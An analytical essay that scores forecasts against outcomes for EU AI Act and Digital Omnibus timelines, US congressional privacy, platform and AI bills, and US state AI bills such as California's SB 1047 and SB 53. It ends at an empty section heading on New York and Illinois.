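| After the deal | Baker McKenzie | Entry into force | End of Jul 2026 | 0 |
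| After the deal | Linklaters | Entry into force | Aug 2026 | −1 |

Baker McKenzie's *Political agreement reached on Digital Omnibus on AI* gave the most precise forecast, with adoption in June and publication "just in time" at the end of July. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* suggested that the law could enter into force in August, a forecast that was slightly too late. If the law had entered into force after 2 August, the high-risk rules it postponed would already have started to apply.

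Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. Both dates appear in a footnote to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text signed on 8 July, and again in the Official Journal. The European Parliament (2026) also gives 16 June in its record of the vote, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on the day. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is probably a one-month error. Cyprus therefore met its target one day early.

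The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators had set entry into force for the third day after publication. Under the usual twenty-day rule, the regulation would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the 2 August deadline.

The Omnibus took less than three months to get from a deal to entry into force, while the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act each took roughly seven or eight. Someone who applied the seven-month rule in May 2026 would have predicted December, more than four months too late. The rule fits laws for which an extra month of work by lawyer-linguists does little harm. The Omnibus would have failed in its purpose if it had missed a specific date, and both institutions knew that date.

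### What moved and what started

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the Omnibus | Change in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 Feb 2025 | unchanged | 0 |
| General-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | unchanged | 0 |
| Transparency, new systems | 2 Aug 2026 | unchanged | 0 |
| Machine-readable marking, systems already on the market | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | +4 |
| National test environments ("sandboxes") | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2027 | +12 |
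| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | +16 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | +12 |

The last three changes count as signed errors only if the new dates hold. Some summaries misstate the length of the Annex I delay. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for both groups of high-risk systems, which makes the one-year delay for regulated products look like two years.

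Companies still had to begin labelling deepfakes and marking AI-generated output on 2 August 2026, and enforcement formally began that day for the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the training duty, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's page about the Act.

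The postponement is permanent for some systems. The high-risk rules cover a system sold before they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that further units of the same model get the same exemption. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 can stay outside the rules as long as its maker does not significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Soares (2026) objected to the exemption before the deal, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The forecast error for an exempt system cannot be measured in months, just as it cannot for a bill that never passes.

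The date is disputed for at least one duty, which requires companies to register certain high-risk systems in an EU database. Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* pointed out that registration seemed to have been delayed to late 2027, although legislators had not postponed the separate article that creates the duty. On a literal reading, registration was still due on 2 August 2026.

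### Forecasts with a number attached

Few people put a probability on any of this. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Metaculus opened a one-day question on the part of the Act that was already in force. *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether, by 31 December, the Commission would designate a model as posing "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties on testing and incident reporting. The 85 forecasters, including bots, put the chance at 35%.

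The 35 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.12 if the Commission designated no model by the deadline and 0.42 if it designated one. That probability looks high for a first formal decision within six weeks, over the year-end break. The Commission had little need to designate a model, because developers must notify it when a model crosses the Act's threshold of computing power, and the law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Forecasters who thought models usually get the systemic-risk label through designation would have set the probability too high.

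Another question, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission's AI Office publish a revised draft*, concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models, which was due under the Act by 2 May 2025 and was late. The question drew 114 forecasters and resolved No. An outcome cannot be scored without a probability, so the two questions together give almost no evidence of how well crowds predict implementation. Companies cared most about whether the high-risk date would hold, and a crowd forecast of that from mid-2025 would have been far more useful.

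### Late standards or a political choice

In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain the delay as a practical necessity, citing late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. If they are right, anyone who followed the standards bodies could have predicted the delay. The Commission had been asking companies about problems with the Act since April 2025, three months before Regnier's denial.

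The weakness of this explanation is that a law can apply without standards, although their absence makes compliance harder and more expensive to prove. Unlike the postponed rules, the rules for general-purpose models started on time without standards, though with no fines for the first year. The Commission had not even requested standards for these models by October 2026, and their code of practice was still unpublished a month before the rules began. The Commission was also responsible for some of the missing guidance, so it was citing its own lateness as a reason for delay.

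The length of the delay was also a political decision, and nobody could have worked out the date of 2 December 2027 from the progress of the standards. The chief executives had asked for two years, the Commission wanted a start date that depended on the standards, and Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates that companies could plan around.

Political choices such as this delay can be forecast. By September 2025 the standards bodies had missed their second deadline, the responsible commissioner had said that late standards might justify a delay, and the EU had recently moved the dates of three other laws. A forecaster with that information should have put the chance of a delay well above 50%, despite what the spokesman had said in July. The same forecast would have been much harder in mid-2024, when the first standards deadline was still ten months away and the EU had not yet postponed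 the deforestation law. Colorado also postponed the start date of its AI law.

The advice to keep preparing for August 2026 was sound even though the date moved. August 2026 remained the legal deadline until 27 July, and in early May the talks had just collapsed. But following the advice was expensive for a company that finished preparing 16 months early, and a lawyer who gave a probability of delay would have helped clients decide how much to spend and when.

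In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, considers most of the changes cosmetic and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In October 2026, 14 months before the Annex III rules were due to apply, one harmonised standard was ready. Legislators had chosen fixed dates over the Commission's mechanism for linking the rules' start to the availability of standards. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to pass another amendment.

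## Privacy, platform and AI bills in the US Congress, 2019–2026

Since 2019, members of Congress have tried to pass a national privacy law, competition rules for the largest platforms, protections for children online and limits on AI, but they have enacted very little of this. Forecasters of EU laws mostly got the date wrong, whereas forecasters of these bills had to judge whether any would become law. These forecasters differed in whether they expected bills to pass, how confident they were, and whether they correctly identified the obstacle that stopped a bill.

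### A privacy law by the end of 2019

In October 2018, five months after the GDPR began to apply, the Republican senator Roger Wicker said that the country needed "a federal law on the books, by the end of 2019". He then became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would have to draft the privacy law. In February 2019 he told reporters that it "would be nice to have it on the president's desk this year", according to Roll Call's *Senate Commerce chairman eyes data privacy bill this year* (2019).

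Many people outside Congress shared his hopes. Bloomberg Law's *2019 Outlook* (2018) predicted that Congress would probably begin an ambitious effort to pass a privacy law, a limited prediction that proved correct. In September, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Privacy Legislation* (2019) recalled a "widespread sentiment" six months earlier that Congress would pass one in 2019, and gave the reasons for it. The GDPR had not ruined the online economy, data breaches had angered members of both parties, and California's privacy law would take effect on 1 January 2020, which gave Congress a deadline.

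The deadline put little pressure on Congress because only one side minded missing it, unlike with the EU's Digital Omnibus in 2026. Many companies wanted Congress to replace California's law, but California's Democrats were content to let it take effect.

Specialist reporters doubted the target from the start. In January, National Journal's *How the Fight Over a Privacy Bill Could Drag On for Years* (2019) pointed to slow first steps, a near-total lack of consensus and a government shutdown. Later that year, IAPP's *Federal US privacy bill unlikely to appear before Congress this year* (2019) relayed a Reuters report in which three people close to the talks said a bill was unlikely even to come before Congress in 2019. They named disputes over consent, over which information counts as private, and over pre-emption, meaning whether the federal law should override state laws on the same subject.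 Pre-emption came up again in nearly every later attempt. A privacy expert at Brookings, who kept predicting a law in 2019, admitted to being "ridiculously optimistic".

### The privacy bill of 2022

On 3 June 2022 Wicker published a draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act with Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have limited the data that companies collect, banned targeted advertising to children under 17 and let people sue over violations. The committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July, and no comprehensive privacy bill had advanced that far before. The bill expired on 3 January 2023 without a vote in the full House.

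Experts were hopeful when the draft appeared. Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP called it "the best shot we've seen in two decades", and others told S&P Global (2022) that passing a law before the November midterm elections would be difficult but the coalition behind the bill would hold together into 2023. The coalition did not hold in that form, and the next comprehensive bill came 22 months after the 2022 draft, from a different pair of sponsors. Lawyers were less hopeful, and Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Unveil Landmark Bipartisan Privacy Proposal* called passage before the midterms "a heavy lift", particularly without the support of Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and thought the bill too weak on enforcement.

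As the bill advanced, specialists became more pessimistic. A week before the committee vote, IAPP (2022) noted that some House members were souring on the pre-emption clause, and suggested that reaching the Senate might bring the bill "closer to its demise". By August the general press was pessimistic too. Axios' *Online privacy bill faces daunting roadblocks* (2022) called the bill "a long shot" because of company lobbying, pre-emption, and tension between the House and the Senate. It also forecast that the bill was unlikely to become law if lawmakers did not vote before the midterms. No vote took place by then, and the bill did not become law. Four days after the Axios article, an industry lobbyist told Marx (2022), in *Momentum could shift on passing landmark privacy legislation*, "You wouldn't bet on Congress passing something this big".

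House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, publicly opposed the bill's pre-emption clause at the start of September. Goodwin's *Pelosi Opposes Proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) described the bill's prospects as depending only on whether she would call a vote. Pallone still believed on 29 September that Congress could enact the law that year. "There is time," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Law Passage Still in Key Democrat's Sights for This Year* (2022). Three months did remain, but by then Pelosi's opposition was a bigger obstacle than time.

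None of these people gave a probability. If "a long shot" means 10%, Axios' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, and if Pallone's belief means 60%, his gets 0.36. Metaculus did ask for a probability on the dispute that mattered most, in *Will the Senate Commerce committee reach an agreement on preemption* (2022). Its 43 forecasters ended at 1%, and the answer was no, but as with the crowds' final forecasts on the AI Act, that figure is little evidence of what they expected in June or July.

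### Platform competition and floor time

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over rivals', much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. That summer, Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic senator who led the effort, argued that it had enough support to pass if Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, scheduled a vote. He never did, and the bill expired on the same day as the privacy bill, by which time the Digital Markets Act was already in force.

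S&P Global wrote on 9 June that a floor vote on "sweeping tech legislation" was expected in the coming weeks, without naming the bill. The forecast was wrong if it referred to Klobuchar's bill, but roughly right if it referred to the subsidies for semiconductor makers, which the Senate voted on in late July. In the same article, William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, described both bills' prospects better. "There are a lot of planes circling the airport trying to land," he said, and few open slots. A sponsor's count of supporters does not show whether a leader will spend a week of Senate time on a bill that divides his own party.

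### The Kids Online Safety Act and the 2024 privacy bill

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers announced a comprehensive privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. That week, House members also introduced a companion to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. ABA Journal's *Could privacy laws be changing?* reported that both efforts could still advance in that Congress.

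The privacy bill stalled in June 2024, when House leaders cancelled the committee meeting that was due to vote on it. The Senate passed the children's bill by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July. A House committee approved its own version in September, but the full House never voted on it. The privacy bill and the children's bill both expired in January 2025.

The 91–3 Senate vote for the children's bill measured support in only one chamber. House Republican leaders worried that the bill's duty of care would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. A forecaster who took the vote to mean an 80% chance of enactment would have scored 0.64. Covington (2024) made the most useful forecast, in November. The law firm concluded that the remaining steps (a House vote, negotiations with the Senate and final passage) would take longer than the Congress had left, even if every key member agreed. It noted that leaders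 might still add the bills to a must-pass year-end package, and it correctly predicted that the children's bill would return in the next Congress.

In 2026 the two chambers reversed roles. On the morning of 29 June, Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that the rival House and Senate proposals still differed over the duty of care. The House then passed its package 267–117 without the duty of care that senators called essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). That evening, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) again identified the competing Senate measure as the problem.

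On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent its version of the Kids Online Safety Act to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The Senate then had to pass the bill and settle its differences with the House before 3 January 2027, when both texts expire. In 2024, too, one chamber had passed a bill and a committee of the other had approved a different one, but neither became law. That precedent gave forecasters in August 2026 good reason to put the chance of enactment well below 50%.

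### The TikTok law

Congress can move quickly on a platform bill. House members introduced the TikTok divestiture bill on 5 March 2024, and the full House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer gave no date for a vote, and press reports called the bill's path in the Senate unclear. House leaders then put a revised version into a package of emergency aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate did not want to delay. President Joe Biden signed the package on 24 April, 50 days after the original bill was introduced. A forecaster who expected the House bill to stall in the Senate, as others had, would have been wrong within six weeks.

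The law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline for part of a weekend, and on 20 January President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if a sale was already under way. Trump extended his pause several times, until a group of mostly American investors took control of the US business in January 2026.

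The signed error for the sale is therefore +12 months. The date in the TikTok statute never changed, whereas the EU needed an amending law to move the date of its high-risk AI rules. Forecasting whether the ban would be enforced on 19 January required predicting the next president's choices as well as Congress's.

### Schumer's "months"

In June 2023 Schumer presented a framework for AI legislation and estimated that Congress would need months rather than years to act on it. He held closed forums with executives and researchers that autumn. In May 2024, eleven months after the estimate, he and three other senators published a roadmap that left committees to draft the legislation.

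The first federal law aimed at a harm from generative AI was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and it was the only enacted law on Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI bills. If this law counts and "months" means no more than twelve, Schumer's estimate was off by about a year. But the law covers only intimate images, and its lead sponsor in the Senate, Ted Cruz, wasn't working from Schumer's framework. If Schumer meant general rules for AI, Congress still hadn't enacted them in December 2026, 41 months after he gave his estimate.

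### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium into their tax-and-spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, because they planned to pass the package through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Under the Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill may contain only provisions that affect the budget, and the Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on which ones qualify.

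Jay Obernolte, a Republican House member who was one of the moratorium's main proponents, thought it had "a good chance", because its drafters had written it to fit the Byrd rule, according to NOTUS. Most other predictions went the other way:

- Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, thought it was "likely to come out", as IAPP reported.
- Vice President JD Vance said, "I don't think that's going to make it in the final bill", in remarks to Politico that IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* relayed.
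- Jason Van Beek, a former senior Senate aide then lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, thought it was so plainly a policy measure that it could not survive the Byrd rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes him.

Forecasters who expected the Byrd rule to stop the moratorium were right that it would fail, but the rule played no part in its failure. Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new federal broadband money, and in late June the parliamentarian ruled that it complied. A tech lobbyist who opposed the measure told Obsolete that "shocking would be an understatement". Anyone whose forecast of failure depended on the Byrd rule should have sharply raised their estimate of the moratorium's chances that week.

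From then on, the better forecasts were vote counts. On 27 June The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democrats would vote to remove the provision, so a handful of the 53 Republicans would be enough. It named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as likely defectors. Obsolete made the same calculation but also warned that the majority leader might put the moratorium back in a final amendment on which Republicans usually vote together.

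Blackburn accepted a five-year version from Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The package became law on 4 July without it, according to Inside Privacy. The outcome was less predictable than the margin suggests, because a day earlier it had still depended on three or four senators. Once Cruz had lost the few Republicans he needed, the party's leaders had good reason to let their members vote together.

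The crowd forecasts of the moratorium are weaker evidence than they look, because both figures date from after the vote. On Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), the crowd put the chance at 3%, but the question stayed open until the end of the year, so that figure measured the chance that Republicans would try again. On Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened only on 30 June, the day before the vote, the crowd put the chance at 0.1%.

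Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had two markets on the moratorium. In *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader argued that the provision could pass only if the Senate in effect ended the filibuster, the delaying tactic that cloture overcomes. The trader's side won, although the parliamentarian's ruling had removed that obstacle.

The other market, Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), shows how hard it is to write resolution criteria for a provision that keeps changing. The question was worded for a flat ban. When Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition, the market's creator decided that a penalty severe enough to act as a ban would count. On 27 June the creator added that a penalty of $500 million per state would not count and that $40 billion might. Traders in those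 two weeks were betting partly on the Senate and partly on how the creator would interpret "ban".

### Pre-emption after the moratorium

Republican leaders tried that autumn to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. On 24 November 2025, traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave it a 38% chance of becoming law by the end of the Congress. Congress passed the defence bill in December without it. By 24 March 2026, Manifold traders had lowered their estimate to 24%. The market had only 13 traders by then, and even a law that pre-empts just one kind of AI regulation would count.

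Trump turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. About two months earlier, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, had predicted that he would issue an unconstitutional order to ban state AI legislation. Traders on Manifold's *SOAI#10* market put the chance that this prediction would be marked correct at 82%. Whether the order is unconstitutional is for the courts to decide, and an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

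Pre-emption proposals in Congress became steadily narrower. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After heavy criticism they took out the part on the most advanced ("frontier") models and introduced it as a separate bill seven weeks later (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

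Interest in AI legislation rose sharply in September. On the 15th, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, was more pessimistic, citing the lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Two days later, Saxena (2026) counted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer, none of which had received a vote in the full House.

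None of the three major proposals on frontier AI had become law by 4 December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to others. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. With thirty days of the Congress left, the SAFE AI Act was still an unintroduced discussion draft. Unless leaders attach one of the proposals to a year-end package, sponsors will have to start again in January 2027.

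### Probabilities for a federal AI law

On 9 September 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026 at 5%, and by 15 October they put it at 1%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, asked nearly the same question in *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*. Its criteria required binding rules aimed at AI itself, and its introduction explained why the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not count. Forecasters there also finished at 1%, and the site's *Forecasted Questions* lists no change in their consensus between 6 June and early December. No such law passed, so both crowds' Brier scores are almost zero.

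Forecasts that ran to the end of 2026 or beyond were higher and less consistent with one another.

| Date of the figure | Site | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Sep 2025 | Metaculus | Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 5% |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Metaculus | Same | 1% |
| Dec 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Same, with stricter criteria | 1% |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Manifold | Federal pre-emption of state AI laws by 3 Jan 2027 | 38% |
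| 24 Mar 2026 | Manifold | Same | 24% |

On 8 January 2026, the three traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 37% chance that a law or executive order would impose a new AI safety requirement on companies that year. A larger Manifold market on the same question stood at 26% on 9 May. On 14 May, traders on Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, who bet real money, put the chance of a law alone at 28%. These prices look inconsistent, because a law or an order should be at least as likely as a law alone. The most likely explanation is that Polymarket's rules count some restrictions that the Manifold question would not.

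Two long-range forecasts on Metaculus are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 its users gave a 25% chance that a law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before January 2029, but a 72% chance that a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028. The second law need not require safety checks, but 72% is very high for any new AI law from a Congress that had passed one narrow bill. Some users may have read the second question as asking which kind of AI would face tighter rules if a law passed.

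In Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, traders estimated the chance of each kind of law separately. In October 2025 they gave restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 43% chance of passing by January 2027, and restrictions on models above a certain size a 13% chance. The higher estimate for deepfake restrictions fits Congress's record, since the only AI law it had passed dealt with intimate images.

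### Who foresaw failure

Sponsors were the worst forecasters of these bills. Wicker, Pallone, Schumer and Obernolte each named a date or expressed confidence, and each was wrong. They were also campaigning for the bills. Vance, who had less at stake in the moratorium, said it would not survive.

Specialists generally saw failure coming before the general press did. National Journal doubted in January 2019 that a privacy law would pass that year, and the IAPP saw the 2022 bill's odds falling a few weeks before Axios called it a long shot. But some specialists were also optimistic, particularly in the first weeks after a draft appeared. By then both parties had agreed on a text, and the people quoted had often worked for years to get that agreement. The most reliable warnings came from those who asked who could stop the bill and what that person wanted. In 2022 the people who could stop it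 were Cantwell and Pelosi, and in 2025 they were a few Republican senators.

The crowds rarely overestimated the chance that Congress would pass a bill on the questions that have closed, but most of the surviving figures date from a question's last weeks or from after the event. Low forecasts are also easy to get right because so few federal bills become law. A 53–2 committee vote gives a bill much better odds than most, but a forecaster who predicted that every bill discussed here would fail would have been wrong only about the TikTok law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The test of a sceptic's skill is therefore what they forecast for those two before they passed. In March 2024, six weeks before Biden signed the TikTok bill, the press was still calling its path through the Senate unclear.

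## AI bills in the US states, 2023–2026

While Congress enacted one narrow AI law, the states enacted dozens a year. Session calendars limit how long a state bill can stay pending, but the legislature may still not pass it, the governor may veto it, and legislators or a court may later stop it from applying on the date in its text. The chance that a law applies on schedule is therefore

P(passes) × P(becomes law, if passed) × P(starts on time, if law).

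A forecaster who thinks each of the three steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones happen, should put the chance of all three at about 51%. Most published forecasts cover only one step, so each should be checked against the step it covers.

### Bills introduced and bills enacted

Predictions that AI bills would multiply were correct. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted the states that took up the subject each year.

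| Year | States where legislators introduced AI bills | States that enacted a law or adopted a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | At least 45 | 31 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 |

The number of bills is a poor guide to how many will pass. By early October 2024, when most sessions were over, MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills, of which 90 had become law. That is 13%, within the 10 to 18% range in Quorum's figures for all state bills that year, so AI bills were about as likely to pass as others, despite the attention they drew. Many of the new laws dealt with narrow matters such as deepfakes.

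Some commentators expected other states to copy Colorado, which in May 2024 became the first state to enact a general law on AI in important decisions about people. As late as autumn 2025, the legal commentator Simon wrote in *Colorado's AI Act* that other states were watching Colorado "as a model". By then, a veto threat had stopped a similar bill in Connecticut, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another. Colorado repealed its own law in May 2026, before it took effect. The laws that did spread from state to state were safety rules for developers of the most advanced models, although the first such bill was vetoed.

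### SB 1047 and the governor's signature

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* reports that the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline to act.

The legislature's large majorities were weak evidence of whether Newsom would sign the bill. Before the final votes, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* that the bill would "come down to one person", since California's legislature never overrides a veto. He added that the bill probably wouldn't reach Newsom if Newsom announced his opposition. Newsom made no such announcement, so the bill's arrival on his desk showed only that he was undecided or keeping quiet.

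Forecasters disagreed mainly about which past bills to compare SB 1047 with. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills and asked why the crowd's estimate was so much higher. A trader replied that the bill was too unusual for that average to apply. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly opposed it, and another participant believed she had never done so before with a state bill by a California Democrat. Newsom also had national ambitions and, unlike a single legislator, would take all the blame for the decision. Seven Democrats had voted against the bill and others had not voted, and one trader read those missing votes as a polite way of voting no.

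| Estimate | Chance of a veto | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's average veto rate | 15% | 0.72 |
| The crowd, as the discussion's title gives it | About 50% | 0.25 |
| One trader in the discussion | 60% | 0.16 |
| Manifold traders, 20 September | 77% | 0.05 |
| Another trader in the discussion | 80% | 0.04 |

The base rate was a poor guide to this bill's fate, although a single bill cannot show that it is a poor guide in general. The crowd's forecasts improved during September. On the 17th Newsom said that he had not made up his mind, as *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) reported, but he also expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry. Three days later traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%. They evidently gave more weight to his concern than to his statement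 that he was undecided.

Manifold prices can move away from what traders think will happen if enough of them bet for other reasons. The trader who put the veto at 60%, for example, had bet against the bill largely as an "emotional hedge", so that the winnings would be some consolation if it failed.

The sites also settled the question by slightly different rules. In California a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline, and Manifold's traders gave that outcome a 6% chance. The Metaculus question required the governor's signature, so a bill that became law unsigned would have counted as a failure. A separate Manifold market used the Metaculus criteria but stood at 23%, the sum of Manifold's 17% for a signature and 6% for no action, which suggests that its traders had overlooked the difference. Polymarket, where 519 people traded about $554,000 on the bill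 according to the market tracker Struct, kept its contract open after a veto in case legislators overrode it. All the rules gave the same result for a veto that was not overridden, so the differences did not affect the outcome.

### SB 53, a year later

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their cost and size and ignored how people used them. He also wrote that California must adopt safety protocols and would not wait for a catastrophe. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reasons, but he did believe the promise, and forecast that Newsom would sign other AI legislation. He feared that it would regulate particular uses of AI, as the EU does. A commenter on the Manifold market *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that next time "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted".

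Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Mowshowitz correctly predicted that rules would come but was wrong about their form, because SB 53 still applies to developers of the largest models, whatever people use those models for.

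Reporters treated the outcome as uncertain until late in the process. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) warned on 27 August that a committee vote two days later could decide whether the effort would "fail for a second straight year". Three weeks later, after both chambers had passed the bill, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) said the governor faced a dilemma and a 13 October deadline. Both articles described the procedure correctly, but neither gave a probability.

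The price on Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* hardly changed. It was 51% in January, 47% in June and 52% on 13 September, as the legislature finished with the bill. In January, 51% was a fair estimate of the chance that a bill would both pass and be signed. By mid-September only the signature remained, so the price should have risen a good deal. The market had just 13 traders then, so few people were probably paying attention. The 52% forecast has a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

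Newsom's 15% veto rate was misleading in 2024 but would have worked well for SB 53, since a forecast with an 85% chance of signature scores 0.02. After vetoing SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, put those recommendations into SB 53, so a veto would have meant rejecting advice that Newsom had asked for.

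### Virginia's veto and Connecticut's threat

Virginia's legislature passed a bill in February 2025 that, like Colorado's law, covered high-risk uses of AI. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. The governor's party was the best clue to the outcome, because Youngkin is a Republican and Democrats held both chambers. The employment law firm Littler later wrote that national momentum for regulating AI had also faded, especially after President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. California's 15% veto rate would have been a poor basis for a forecast in Virginia because the two states' politics differed.

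Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont said in 2024 that he would veto a similar bill, and it stalled before reaching him. Lamont and the legislature's majority are both Democrats, so its leaders had little to gain from making him carry out the threat, whereas Virginia's Democrats could pass their bill and leave a Republican governor to defend the veto.

This complicates the formula above, because the chance of a signature depends on why the legislature passed the bill, and the chance of passage depends on what the governor has said about it. In a state like Connecticut, multiplying an ordinary passage rate by an ordinary signature rate counts the threat of a veto twice, because the passage rate already reflects the bills that the threat stopped. In a state with divided government, the same method understates the risk of a veto.

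Connecticut passed an AI law in 2026, and its first requirements took effect on 1 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). One requires employers to disclose, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether the layoffs involved AI. Lamont's threat had been a good forecast of the 2024 session, but not of whether Connecticut would eventually pass an AI law.

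### New York and Illinois

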